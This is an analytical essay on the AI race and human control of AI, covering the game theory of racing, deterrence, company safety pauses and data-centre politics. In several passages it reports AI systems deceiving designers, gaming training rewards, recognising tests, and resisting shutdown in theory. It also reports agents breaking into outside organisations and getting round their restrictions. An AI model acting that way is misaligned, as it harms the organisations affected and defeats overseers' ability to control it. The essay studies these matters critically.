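Alexandr Wang, then head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, came close to asserting both premises in an essay he posted on 22 November 2026. The day before, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's Claude model. Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where American scientists built the first atomic bomb, and he called the bomb "a homework problem" by comparison (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*).

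Wang reasoned that the hypothesis may be the hardest problem people have ever devised, so a model that can help prove it doesn't lack intelligence. He considered AI research much easier. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes Wang's list of what models still lack: "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Wang thought AI could soon automate its own research and improve itself, after which nearly every field could advance faster than humans can follow.

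This is a lot to infer from one proof, which other mathematicians had not yet verified. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof doesn't require a laboratory. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, so the "experimentation" on Wang's list could take longer than all the thinking.

Wang's claim about control is narrower than the second premise. According to TheWrap, he found it "hard to imagine" people controlling "fully unconstrained" recursive self-improvement, or a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than humans in every field. That leaves open whether people could control self-improvement within limits, or a machine twice as capable as they are. He also called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable. He strongly believed that AI could give all humans more power over their lives, though probably only if the whole industry left its "default path".

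Wang had been blunter the year before in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper he wrote with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They wrote that once people start "full-throttle" self-improvement, "losing control is highly likely and the default". They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, so that 10,000 copies would do the work of a million researchers. Developers couldn't safely rehearse the later stages of such a process, and their initial safeguards would be only partly reliable. Wang joined Meta later that year.

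*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives further reasons for pessimism. Current systems sometimes deceive their designers, knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training, and often recognise when someone is testing them. Whatever its goal, a superintelligence would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not pursue that goal afterwards. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. But the paper also cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The evidence makes loss of control a serious danger, though it does not establish that nobody could prevent it.

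Even if both premises are true, the critics' conclusion is too strong. In his 1987 book, Bratman discusses a pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. The pilot expects the deaths but doesn't intend them, since they don't further his plan. Someone can likewise support the AI race and expect humans to lose control of AI without intending that outcome. But the pilot could not also promise the parents that their children would be safe, and a politician who has pledged to keep AI under human control has made that kind of promise.

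If its premises are true, the argument therefore proves a logical inconsistency, but only for people who are racing to superintelligence, because nothing they could do would let them both reach it and stay in control. If control would only *probably* fail, the conflict is practical, and the critic is really accusing them of recklessness. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a standard from the Manhattan Project. Its scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A government that accepts a 10 percent chance of losing control accepts a risk about 33,000 times as high.

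Most politicians can reply that they are racing for something less than superintelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) wouldn't count ordinary technological competition as the race they oppose, because it has no finish line ("There is no GDP race"). Bessent's aim of staying ahead therefore seems to escape the charge of incoherence. But if the rival keeps going, staying ahead will eventually mean reaching superintelligence first. A politician who gives this reply therefore needs either a point at which he would stop or an agreement that stops his rival.

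Another reply is that limits can rise as safety improves, as OpenAI proposes. In a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, a developer has a *safety range*, the level of capability it can handle safely, and a *capability frontier*, the level it has reached. Development is safe while the frontier stays within the range. Tests can warn that the frontier is about to leave the range, but the warning is useless unless the developer can then stop. Carlsmith calls the ability to stop *capability restraint*, and competition weakens it. Rising limits are therefore compatible with racing only if the leader is prepared to wait for safety to improve.

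Optimists reply that control may be achievable and that racing could even help, because better models give safety researchers something realistic to study and may do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the pace, each generation of models is current for half as long, so researchers learn less from it before a more dangerous one arrives. An optimist could say that AI systems that are better at research will learn more in half the time, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

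Making AI controllable would also leave other dangers in place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers: takeover by a disobedient AI, misuse of an obedient one, a war to stop a rival from getting AI, collapse from rapid disruption, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 23 percent, and making AI perfectly obedient would lower it only to 19 percent. An executive who relies on technical progress may therefore keep the promise that developers can correct their systems but still break the promise that society steers its own future.

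Some critics of the industry reject the charge because they don't expect superintelligence. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, sees no risk that it is coming and thinks the danger is the people who own the technology. On her view, a race could still cause society to lose control, but through concentrated power.

Wang isn't inconsistent, since he denies that the default path is the only one. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the essay's main argument but pointed out that Wang never wrote that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should intervene to stop it. In Bratman's terms, Wang had an end but no means of achieving it. The next day Wang pointed to the September accord and Zuckerberg's compute proposal, but neither specifies how much self-improvement is too much.

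### The charge that the race defeats itself

Some critics grant the racers' view of the world and argue that it is a reason not to race. Their premises are:

1. The first country to build superintelligence gains decisive power over all others.
2. Governments will take great risks to avoid living at a rival's mercy.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage or attack a project that is close to winning.
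4. If the project wins anyway, the people who command the AI gain the same power over their own country.

It follows that racing endangers both national security and self-government, the two things that racers want to protect.

Katzke and Futerman think a country is unlikely to avoid attack by keeping its project secret, because a rival could watch the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers. If the rival's spies can steal the model, the leader loses its lead, and if they can't, the rival's only remaining option is force. Managing power within the country is just as hard. We want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and a superintelligence would likewise have to put the constitution above its operators' instructions.

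They describe war, loss of control and concentrated power as successive barriers to winning. A government that gives itself an 80 percent chance of getting past each one has only about a 51 percent chance of getting past all three.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that rivals would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, which would make war less likely but also make them careless about control. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The two sides could also misjudge each other's strength, since AI is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, and both might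 enter a crisis expecting to win.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries. Each number in the table is what a country gets, and higher is better. The last row is Katzke and Futerman's version, which is on a different scale.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
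| After doubting that winning gives decisive power | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On the racers' view, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries race and get 2 when they could have had 3 by holding back. The third row reflects doubts that winning gives decisive power. A country may need a huge lead to dominate others, and a rival can shrink that lead by theft or sabotage. A country that races while the other holds back then does no better than if both had held back.

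Even so, a country still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing against a rival that races. If it has any doubt about the rival, and its own choice has no influence on the rival's, racing remains the better bet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore rely on the claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. Let a be the chance that the rival races if we do, and b the chance if we don't. With the numbers in the third row, restraint is better when

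3 − 3b > 3 − 2a, or equivalently b < 2a/3.

If China were 90 percent likely to race if America raced, American restraint would have to lower that likelihood to below 60 percent. The exact figures matter little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim only that the order of the payoffs is right. They think no real race to AGI had begun by 2025, so restraint could have a large effect.

The case for restraint is much stronger with Katzke and Futerman's numbers. On those numbers, a country should hold back unless it is at least 89 percent sure that its rival will race, even if it can't influence the rival. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to hold back too. Whether racing is foolish thus depends heavily on how much worse a race would be than mutual restraint.

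Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government has reason to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it fears Chinese domination as much as extinction, it will build. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10 percent would reverse that decision, which is why they emphasize verification so much.

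Hendrycks and colleagues accept that rivals would sabotage a project on the verge of dominance, but they see this as a source of stability. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear powers from attacking one another. A state has little reason to bid for a monopoly on superintelligence if it expects rivals to disable its project. Rivals could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then turn to open cyberattacks and, in an extreme case, strikes on data centres. The threat also discourages carelessness, because rivals have as much to fear from a superintelligence that escapes human control as from one that obeys the state that built it.

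To keep this standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and open AI projects to inspection. Burying a data centre for protection could multiply its construction time by three to five, and rivals could still sabotage it from inside. Countries would still compete by making their own chips and adopting AI in their economies and armies.

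A politician who relies on mutual sabotage for safety could coherently support the AI race and pledge to keep AI under human control. But they would have to give up on reaching superintelligence alone, so they couldn't also promise to win a winner-take-all race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence worth studying but doubt that it would last. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to build dangerous systems without huge data centres for a rival to target. If projects become hard to hack, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and a government might fire one at the wrong building. Inspection would have to be very good to prevent that. Deterrence also works only if every major government believes in the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and want countries to use the time to build trust through verification.

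If its premises hold, this charge shows that there is a practical conflict. A country could still win the race, avoid war and keep its freedoms, but racing would make that less likely. The charge largely doesn't apply to someone who wants only a general technological advantage. He can even share safety research with his rival, because no country gains when another loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons while the two were still competing to build such weapons.

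### The charge of insincerity

The last charge concerns people's conduct:

1. A sincere commitment governs what people do even when keeping it is costly.
2. In 2026, companies whose leaders professed both commitments had to choose between safety and speed.
3. They put safety first only when it was brief or cheap.

Critics conclude that the leaders didn't mean what they promised about control. If the premises hold, this proves insincerity and nothing more.

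Two incidents forced the choice. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe what the companies paused in response to their safety problems. Press Trust of India and Associated Press covered a wider pause at OpenAI in September, and Reuters relayed The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had shelved a new model. Wang mentioned Meta's delay in his post of 23 November, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces.

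| Step | Trigger | Length | Cost | What resumed or followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training aimed at deployment (August) | The Hugging Face break-in and growing cyber capabilities | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Training time | Training; GPT-6 Astra went to selected customers from 3 September |
| Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training (summer) | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks for the training | Testing and training time | New models on 1 and 22 September |
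| OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent got round its internet restrictions | Until OpenAI was confident in added safeguards | A real competitive disadvantage, by its own account | OpenAI set a condition for resuming |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Beyond the planned October release | A flagship release | GPT-6 Astra remained the flagship |
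| Meta delayed Muse | Safety and security concerns | "Months", according to Wang | Months without the product | A later launch, on Wang's wording |

Accounts differ on what triggered the September pause. Press Trust of India traced it to the agent that got round its restrictions on 20 September, while Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

The August pause was a small sacrifice compared with what was at stake. It lasted two weeks, which is about 6 percent of an eight-month lead. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving a gigawatt of H100s idle for that long would waste about $470 million, but OpenAI had stopped only some of its training and could use the chips for other work. The September pause was probably a bigger sacrifice, because it covered more of the company's work and had no fixed end. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after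 the incident that led to that pause.

A brief pause is evidence of sincerity, but only weak evidence, because an insincere company might pause too. A break-in brings lawyers, worried customers and politicians, and by September Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face case, according to Axios. What matters is how much more likely a sincere company is to pause:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × P(pause, if sincere) / P(pause, if insincere).

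Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the company is sincere. He thinks 90 percent of sincere companies would pause for two weeks, as would 60 percent of insincere ones. Seeing the two-week pause raises his confidence in the company's sincerity to 60 percent. If he also thinks 30 percent of sincere companies would pause for six months, but only 2 percent of insincere ones, a six-month pause would have raised his confidence to 94 percent.

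The absence of a long pause counts only slightly against the company, since 70 percent of the sincere companies wouldn't have taken one either. If he treats the two observations as independent, he ends up at about 52 percent, almost where he started. People who trusted OpenAI before August and people who didn't could both reasonably keep their opinions.

Why a company pauses can be a better sign of its sincerity than how long it pauses. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, before the public had access to the model. That is stronger evidence of sincerity than a pause after an intrusion that another company had already made public. Still, OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by then, and releasing a model that had failed such a test could have been bad for business as well as dangerous.

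Events after the August pause were less reassuring. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. It had just classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber danger, though it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Less than three weeks later, another agent got past its restrictions. This failure suggests that two weeks were too short to address the wider problem. It doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere in August, because engineers can fix one fault honestly and miss the next.

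Meta's delay is harder to judge. Wang gave no dates, and a product can be late for many reasons, of which safety makes a company look best. Zuckerberg also cited the delay in September while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Notizie.it's *Meta AI* contrasts his rejection of a coordinated slowdown with Wang's call for the whole industry to change course. Both men may be sincere, but if changing course means slowing down, Meta can't do what both of them recommend.

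In the companies' defence, competition can push even sincere developers to take fewer precautions. A company may also do more than its written policy requires. Months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, it paused some of its riskier training. But such pauses weaken the claim that a company can never stop alone, and executives who repeat that claim will have to explain why a longer pause is impossible.

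The record is a poor test of politicians, because the companies decided to stop and bore the consequences themselves. Trump gave up nothing when OpenAI paused, and a few days later he promised never to stifle the technology. OpenAI's condition for resuming after September is a better test of the company than the length of its pause. If it publishes the added safeguards and lets independent evaluators check them before training resumes, outsiders will be able to judge whether the pause changed anything.

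## How parties, voters and governments have framed the trade-off

Politicians show how they weigh AI leadership against control through the laws they pass or block and how they describe the choice to voters. Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, American politicians described it in four ways. Some said the race with China mattered most, and others said safety would help America lead. Others said data centres were bad for the people living near them, and a few wanted AI development to stop.

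### Four descriptions of the choice

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 and Trump's slogan "Whoever wins SI wins" both present the race as decisive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying lawmakers should out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". This framing identifies a real drawback of caution, which is that a rival may keep going while the leader waits. It leaves out how long the lead is and what the leader will do with it. It also treats very different rules alike, so that a noise limit in Ohio and a safety test in California both count as helping China, though only the test concerns how AI behaves.

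After the midterms, Trump gave a different reason. According to ABC Color, he wrote that he was 100 percent in favour of super intelligence, called it gold, and said only foolish leaders would refuse the riches. The difference matters because a town can more reasonably turn down money than national survival.

Huang and many Democrats say that safety and leadership support each other. Abiri finds that Democrats in Congress have tended to argue that good guardrails promote American leadership, while Republicans have warned of overreach. Sam Altman asked senators in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which puts speed first if it means accepting only rules that cause no delay.

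Politicians who treat data centres as a problem for people living nearby talk about who bears the burden of the AI race. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, told voters that they "don't want these irresponsible, burdensome, reckless A.I. data centers", according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. These politicians rarely discuss what the chips are used for or whether anyone can correct the AI systems trained on them.

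Senator Bernie Sanders wants a national pause on new data centres and has promised a bill to impose one, according to Particle.news' *Pew Survey Shows Rising Public Opposition to Data Centers*. When he first proposed the pause in December 2025, he said it would give democracy a chance to catch up, so he was concerned about society's control over AI as well as electricity bills. He treats the speed of AI development as something voters can choose, but developers could keep training better models in existing data centres, and Chinese developers could keep building new ones. By contrast, the Statement on Superintelligence would allow new data centres but forbid using them to develop superintelligence.

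### The midterm results

Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress, and concerns about data centres contributed to the Republican defeat, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. About three-quarters of voters in the AP Voter Poll opposed a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) cites exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not their most important issue. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship, both made data centres central to their campaigns.

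Voters in ten states also passed all but one of 41 local measures, according to ABC Color, which cites the election site Ballotpedia. The one that failed was in Harwood, North Dakota. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) lists an outright ban in Ohio, a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage among the measures that passed. More than 530 counties and towns had already restricted or banned data centres by August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

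The number of votes the issue changed is harder to estimate. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which the share of people living near a data centre who planned to vote Democratic rose from 54 to 61 percent between May and October. Nationwide, it rose from 53 to 55 percent. But people who live within a mile or so of a data centre are a small part of any national sample, so some of the difference between the two increases could be chance.

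The Talking Points Memo article found that opponents of local data centres preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48 to 25 percent. The association remained after accounting for party, ideology and demographics, but some voters may have chosen the party first and then adopted its view of data centres. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican.

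### What the pollsters asked

Most of the polls asked about a data centre near the respondent's home. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* used the same wording as Gallup's question about nuclear power plants, so the results are comparable. In March 2026, 71 percent opposed a local data centre and 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant. Opposition to local nuclear plants has not exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

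A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that about six in ten respondents supported limiting the number of new data centres, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that a poll by *The New York Times* and Siena University found 61 percent opposed to building data centres for AI anywhere "in the U.S." So some people oppose data centres even when they wouldn't be built nearby.

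Respondents answer differently when they can choose rules instead of a yes or no. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, offered three views, and the most popular was that data centres bring benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules.

| Poll | When (2026) | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
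| AP Voter Poll | November election | A new data centre in the voter's community | About 75% opposed |
| Times/Siena | Early September | Data centres for AI in the United States | 61% opposed, 34% in favour |
| Survey in Talking Points Memo | August | A data centre in the respondent's community | 65% opposed |
| Pew Research Center | 20 July to 9 August | Comfort with a new one operating in the area | 60% not too or not at all comfortable |
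| ARI | 17 to 19 July | Choice of three views | 14% support building, 42% want stronger rules, 29% would limit building |
| AP-NORC | 6 to 24 July | Limiting the number of new data centres | About 60% in favour of limits |
| Gallup | 2 to 18 March | Data centres for AI in the local area | 71% opposed, 48% strongly |

The August survey appears to be a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll. WAMC's *As Westfield data center permit vote looms* reports that only one in nine Americans in that poll supported building data centres.

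Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that the share of adults who call data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 percent in January to 54 percent in August. Part of that rise came from people learning what a data centre is. A quarter of adults had heard nothing about them in January, and only 12 percent in August. Among those who had heard of them, 53 percent gave the negative answer in January, according to the questionnaire published by Pew Research Center (2026). The August figure for the same group is

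54 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 61 percent.

Opinion among informed people therefore worsened by about 8 points, roughly half of the headline change.

Pew asked about the effects of data centres on the environment, home energy costs, nearby quality of life, local jobs and local tax revenue. It didn't ask whether data centres make AI harder to control, so its results can't show how many people think so.

### Bills, water and land

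Polls that let people answer in their own words are better evidence of why they object to data centers. Half of the opponents in Gallup's April follow-up mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About one in five mentioned quality of life, and a similar share economic costs such as higher bills. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* puts negative views of AI itself at 14 percent in the same poll.

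In the August survey, 28 percent of respondents cited environmental harm, 15 percent quality of life and 10 percent utility costs, while 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. The Times/Siena poll found somewhat more concern about the technology, with 18 percent citing distrust or dislike of AI and another 10 percent its regulation. Most people who oppose data centres are therefore worried about the water supply, electricity bills and nearby land, and are not asking for superintelligence to be kept under control.

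Opposition to local data centres has also grown without a matching change in views of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent between a spring survey and one that ended in July, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed at 39 percent. Frequent users of AI were more optimistic about it than people who never used it, but about as likely to oppose a data centre nearby.

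A randomised experiment at the University of Virginia compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* concludes that people judge the other three on their own merits, but judge a proposed data centre by their opinion of the AI industry as a whole. CBS News likewise found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who think it will help society are more open to them.

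These findings can fit together, since a steady dislike of the AI industry could turn into opposition to data centres as more people heard about them. But the most frequent users of AI object to data centres no less than other people do, which suggests that the opposition isn't only to AI. The dislike of AI also extends well beyond a fear of losing control of it. In the Annenberg survey, people expected the worst effects to be on privacy, children's safety online and jobs.

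When pollsters ask directly, voters say they want AI under control. About seven in ten told Quinnipiac University that they would prefer a candidate who supports guardrails and slowing down a bit over one who wants to push ahead, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). In a separate question, nearly three-quarters opposed a data centre in their community. The first result gives politicians some support for regulating frontier models, but the second does not show a mandate for it.

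### Holding one view without the other

Someone can oppose a nearby data centre and still want America to lead in AI. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, declared in 2025 that his state would be a global centre for Google's AI data centres. In August 2026 he paused data centre construction across Texas. PBS reports that he complained developers hadn't worked with the state or local governments and had "dug their own graves". His complaint was about how companies behaved in Texas and was separate from his views on China.

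Hinojosa, his opponent, called the change a political ploy. The timing gives some support to that charge, but politicians are also supposed to respond when voters object. According to Mother Jones, an Alabama candidate for governor changed position even faster, dismissing fears about data centres as "bullcrap" in July and running on strict regulation by October.

Many Republican voters share Abbott's combination of views. In April 2026, 47 to 52 percent of them supported building data centres nationally, while 53 to 55 percent opposed building them locally, according to Change Research (2026). Since the two ranges add up to at least 100 percent, some of these voters may well have given both answers. They would want the country to have the computing power, but with the data centres and their turbines in another county. Any one voter can hold this view consistently, but if every county refuses,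 the data centres won't be built.

In February 2024, Yoshua Bengio urged Canada to build a public supercomputer for about a billion Canadian dollars, so that researchers outside the big companies would have computing power. He has since signed the Statement on Superintelligence and the Pro-Human Declaration. These positions are consistent, because giving researchers computing power doesn't require anyone to build a superintelligence.

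Other supporters of data centres want the jobs rather than a win in the AI race. When about a hundred tradespeople rallied for a planned data centre in Westfield, Massachusetts, in September 2026, a carpenters' union organiser told WAMC that the jobs would "help put food on their table". A carpenter could support the project for that reason and also vote for a ban on superintelligence.

In some polls, respondents must choose between American leadership in AI and local limits on data centres, so the results don't show how many people want both. In one reported by Issues & Insights (2026), 53 percent of Republicans would rather limit the impact of data centres and 36 percent would rather maintain American leadership. Some of the 53 percent may want America to lead as much as the 36 percent do, but with better rules on water.

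### Trump's tax and OpenAI's compact

On 20 November 2026, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. He said he hadn't yet told his staff, and it was unclear how the government would enforce the tax. He compared building data centres abroad to making advanced chips abroad, which he considers very destructive to the United States.

The tax could help keep AI under human control by keeping data centres where the government can inspect them, but Trump didn't give that reason and proposed no inspections. The tax could also slow American companies down, since a company that faces a moratorium at home and a tax abroad may build less. Google already has data centres in Asia and Europe, and a tax on new ones would make it harder for American companies to serve customers there. That would conflict with the administration's aim of equipping allies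 with American technology.

Voters may not share his priority either. The Rainey Center found that 48 percent of respondents would put local concerns about electricity and water first, even if that meant more data centres were built overseas, while 28 percent would make it easier to build them at home.

Trump advised American communities to bargain over data centres. "They have plenty of money. Take it," he said, suggesting lower utility bills, money for teachers or direct payments to residents. This is a sensible answer to someone who would accept the noise at the right price, but paying the neighbours does nothing for someone in another state who fears the AI that the data centre will train.

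OpenAI had offered communities terms of its own two days after the election. Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) quotes its National Community Compact at length. OpenAI would:

- pay the full cost of its electricity and the infrastructure to supply it, with financial guarantees in case it cancels a project;
- draw up a water plan, and publish each site's water and electricity use as well as independent noise studies;
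- avoid secrecy agreements with public officials, apart from narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets;
- publish the jobs it expects to create and report on hiring every year.

These promises are more specific than most of the human-control pledges. A resident can check a noise study, and a utility knows whether OpenAI has paid it. The promises also go further than the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which covered only the cost of power. But the compact applies only to future sites that OpenAI both owns and operates, and OpenAI reportedly rents most of its capacity.

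The quoted commitments in OpenAI's compact don't mention safety tests or a way to stop a dangerous model. OpenAI connects the compact to the race, writing that investments which help America compete globally can also help communities prosper. Companies are therefore answering most of the objections that voters raise, and could win permission to build without anyone deciding how to control what they build.

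### Whether the race makes governments give up regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that fear of losing the AI race leads governments to give up safety rules. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and attributes it to many policymakers worldwide. He argues that each country drops rules because its rival might, which makes all of them less safe.

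Abiri thinks giving up regulation for speed makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation substantially, and a faster, less regulated country is more secure. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. If leads shrink that quickly, a country gains very little by giving up rules to get one.

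The same fact complicates his argument, because dangerous abilities that spread within months will also reach a country that regulates its own developers well. On the second assumption, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. But he notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A carmaker can sell the cleaner engine that a rule forces it to design, while a laboratory that has to hold back a model for six months may have nothing extra to sell.

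His account fits the American federal government quite well. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and he asked for a federal law to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he needed the courts or Congress, and his party lost Congress in November 2026.

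US states have mostly not slowed AI development to keep it under human control. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers finished amending it in 2026. From January 2027 it will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its requirements are roughly the same as those in California's 2025 law, so neither state forces frontier developers to go much slower. In the summer of 2026, New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres.

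Trump's December order called for a federal law that would override many state rules on AI models but leave most state rules on data-centre infrastructure in place. The White House was therefore more willing to override state laws on controlling AI than those that can stop a data centre from being built, even though the AI race relies on data centres.

The race argument probably works less well on governors than on presidents, because voters blame governors for electricity bills and presidents for losing to China. Abiri's evidence from China is also mixed. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a draft plan for blanket licensing, which fits his thesis, but they kept security assessments and required developers to register their algorithms. The race argument weakens some rules, but it doesn't lead every government to abandon them.

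### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In a plan published in April 2025, the European Union declared that it wants to become a global leader in AI. It also regulates frontier models by law. The EU intends to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 700,000 that one gigawatt of power can run.

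Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. A gigawatt data centre of H100 chips would perform that many operations in about ten hours. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

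Competition has weakened other parts of the Act. The EU postponed many of the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 amid worries about European competitiveness. This is some evidence for Abiri's view. But the EU kept the duties for the most capable models, and those duties matter most for whether a developer can correct its system.

The United Kingdom funds computing power and tests frontier models, but has no comparable law. Its January 2025 plan aims to multiply public AI computing power twentyfold by 2030 and sets up "AI Growth Zones" where data centres get planning permission and power faster. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models, sometimes before release, with the developers' agreement. It can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but the company decides how to respond. In 2024 the government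 promised to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026.

The EU comes closer to reconciling the two aims. A European developer could train a frontier model in a gigafactory, and the Commission could stop it from selling the model. In Bratman's terms, the EU has filled in some of the steps that both of its plans need. But it has given up little to do so, because most of the developers it restrains are American. Its commitment to both aims would only really be tested if a European model failed a safety evaluation when it was about to catch up with the leaders. The British government also pursues both aims, but has yet to decide which takes priority when its own testers find a serious fault.

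European politicians may also face less pressure from voters. *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a presentation by the polling company Public First, calls strong opposition "uniquely American" for now. Support for building more AI data centres differs only slightly, though, at about 30 percent among British, German and French voters and 26 percent among Americans, according to BizPac Review's *Americans really don't want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (2026). Opposition may be weaker in Europe simply because there have been fewer proposals to object to.
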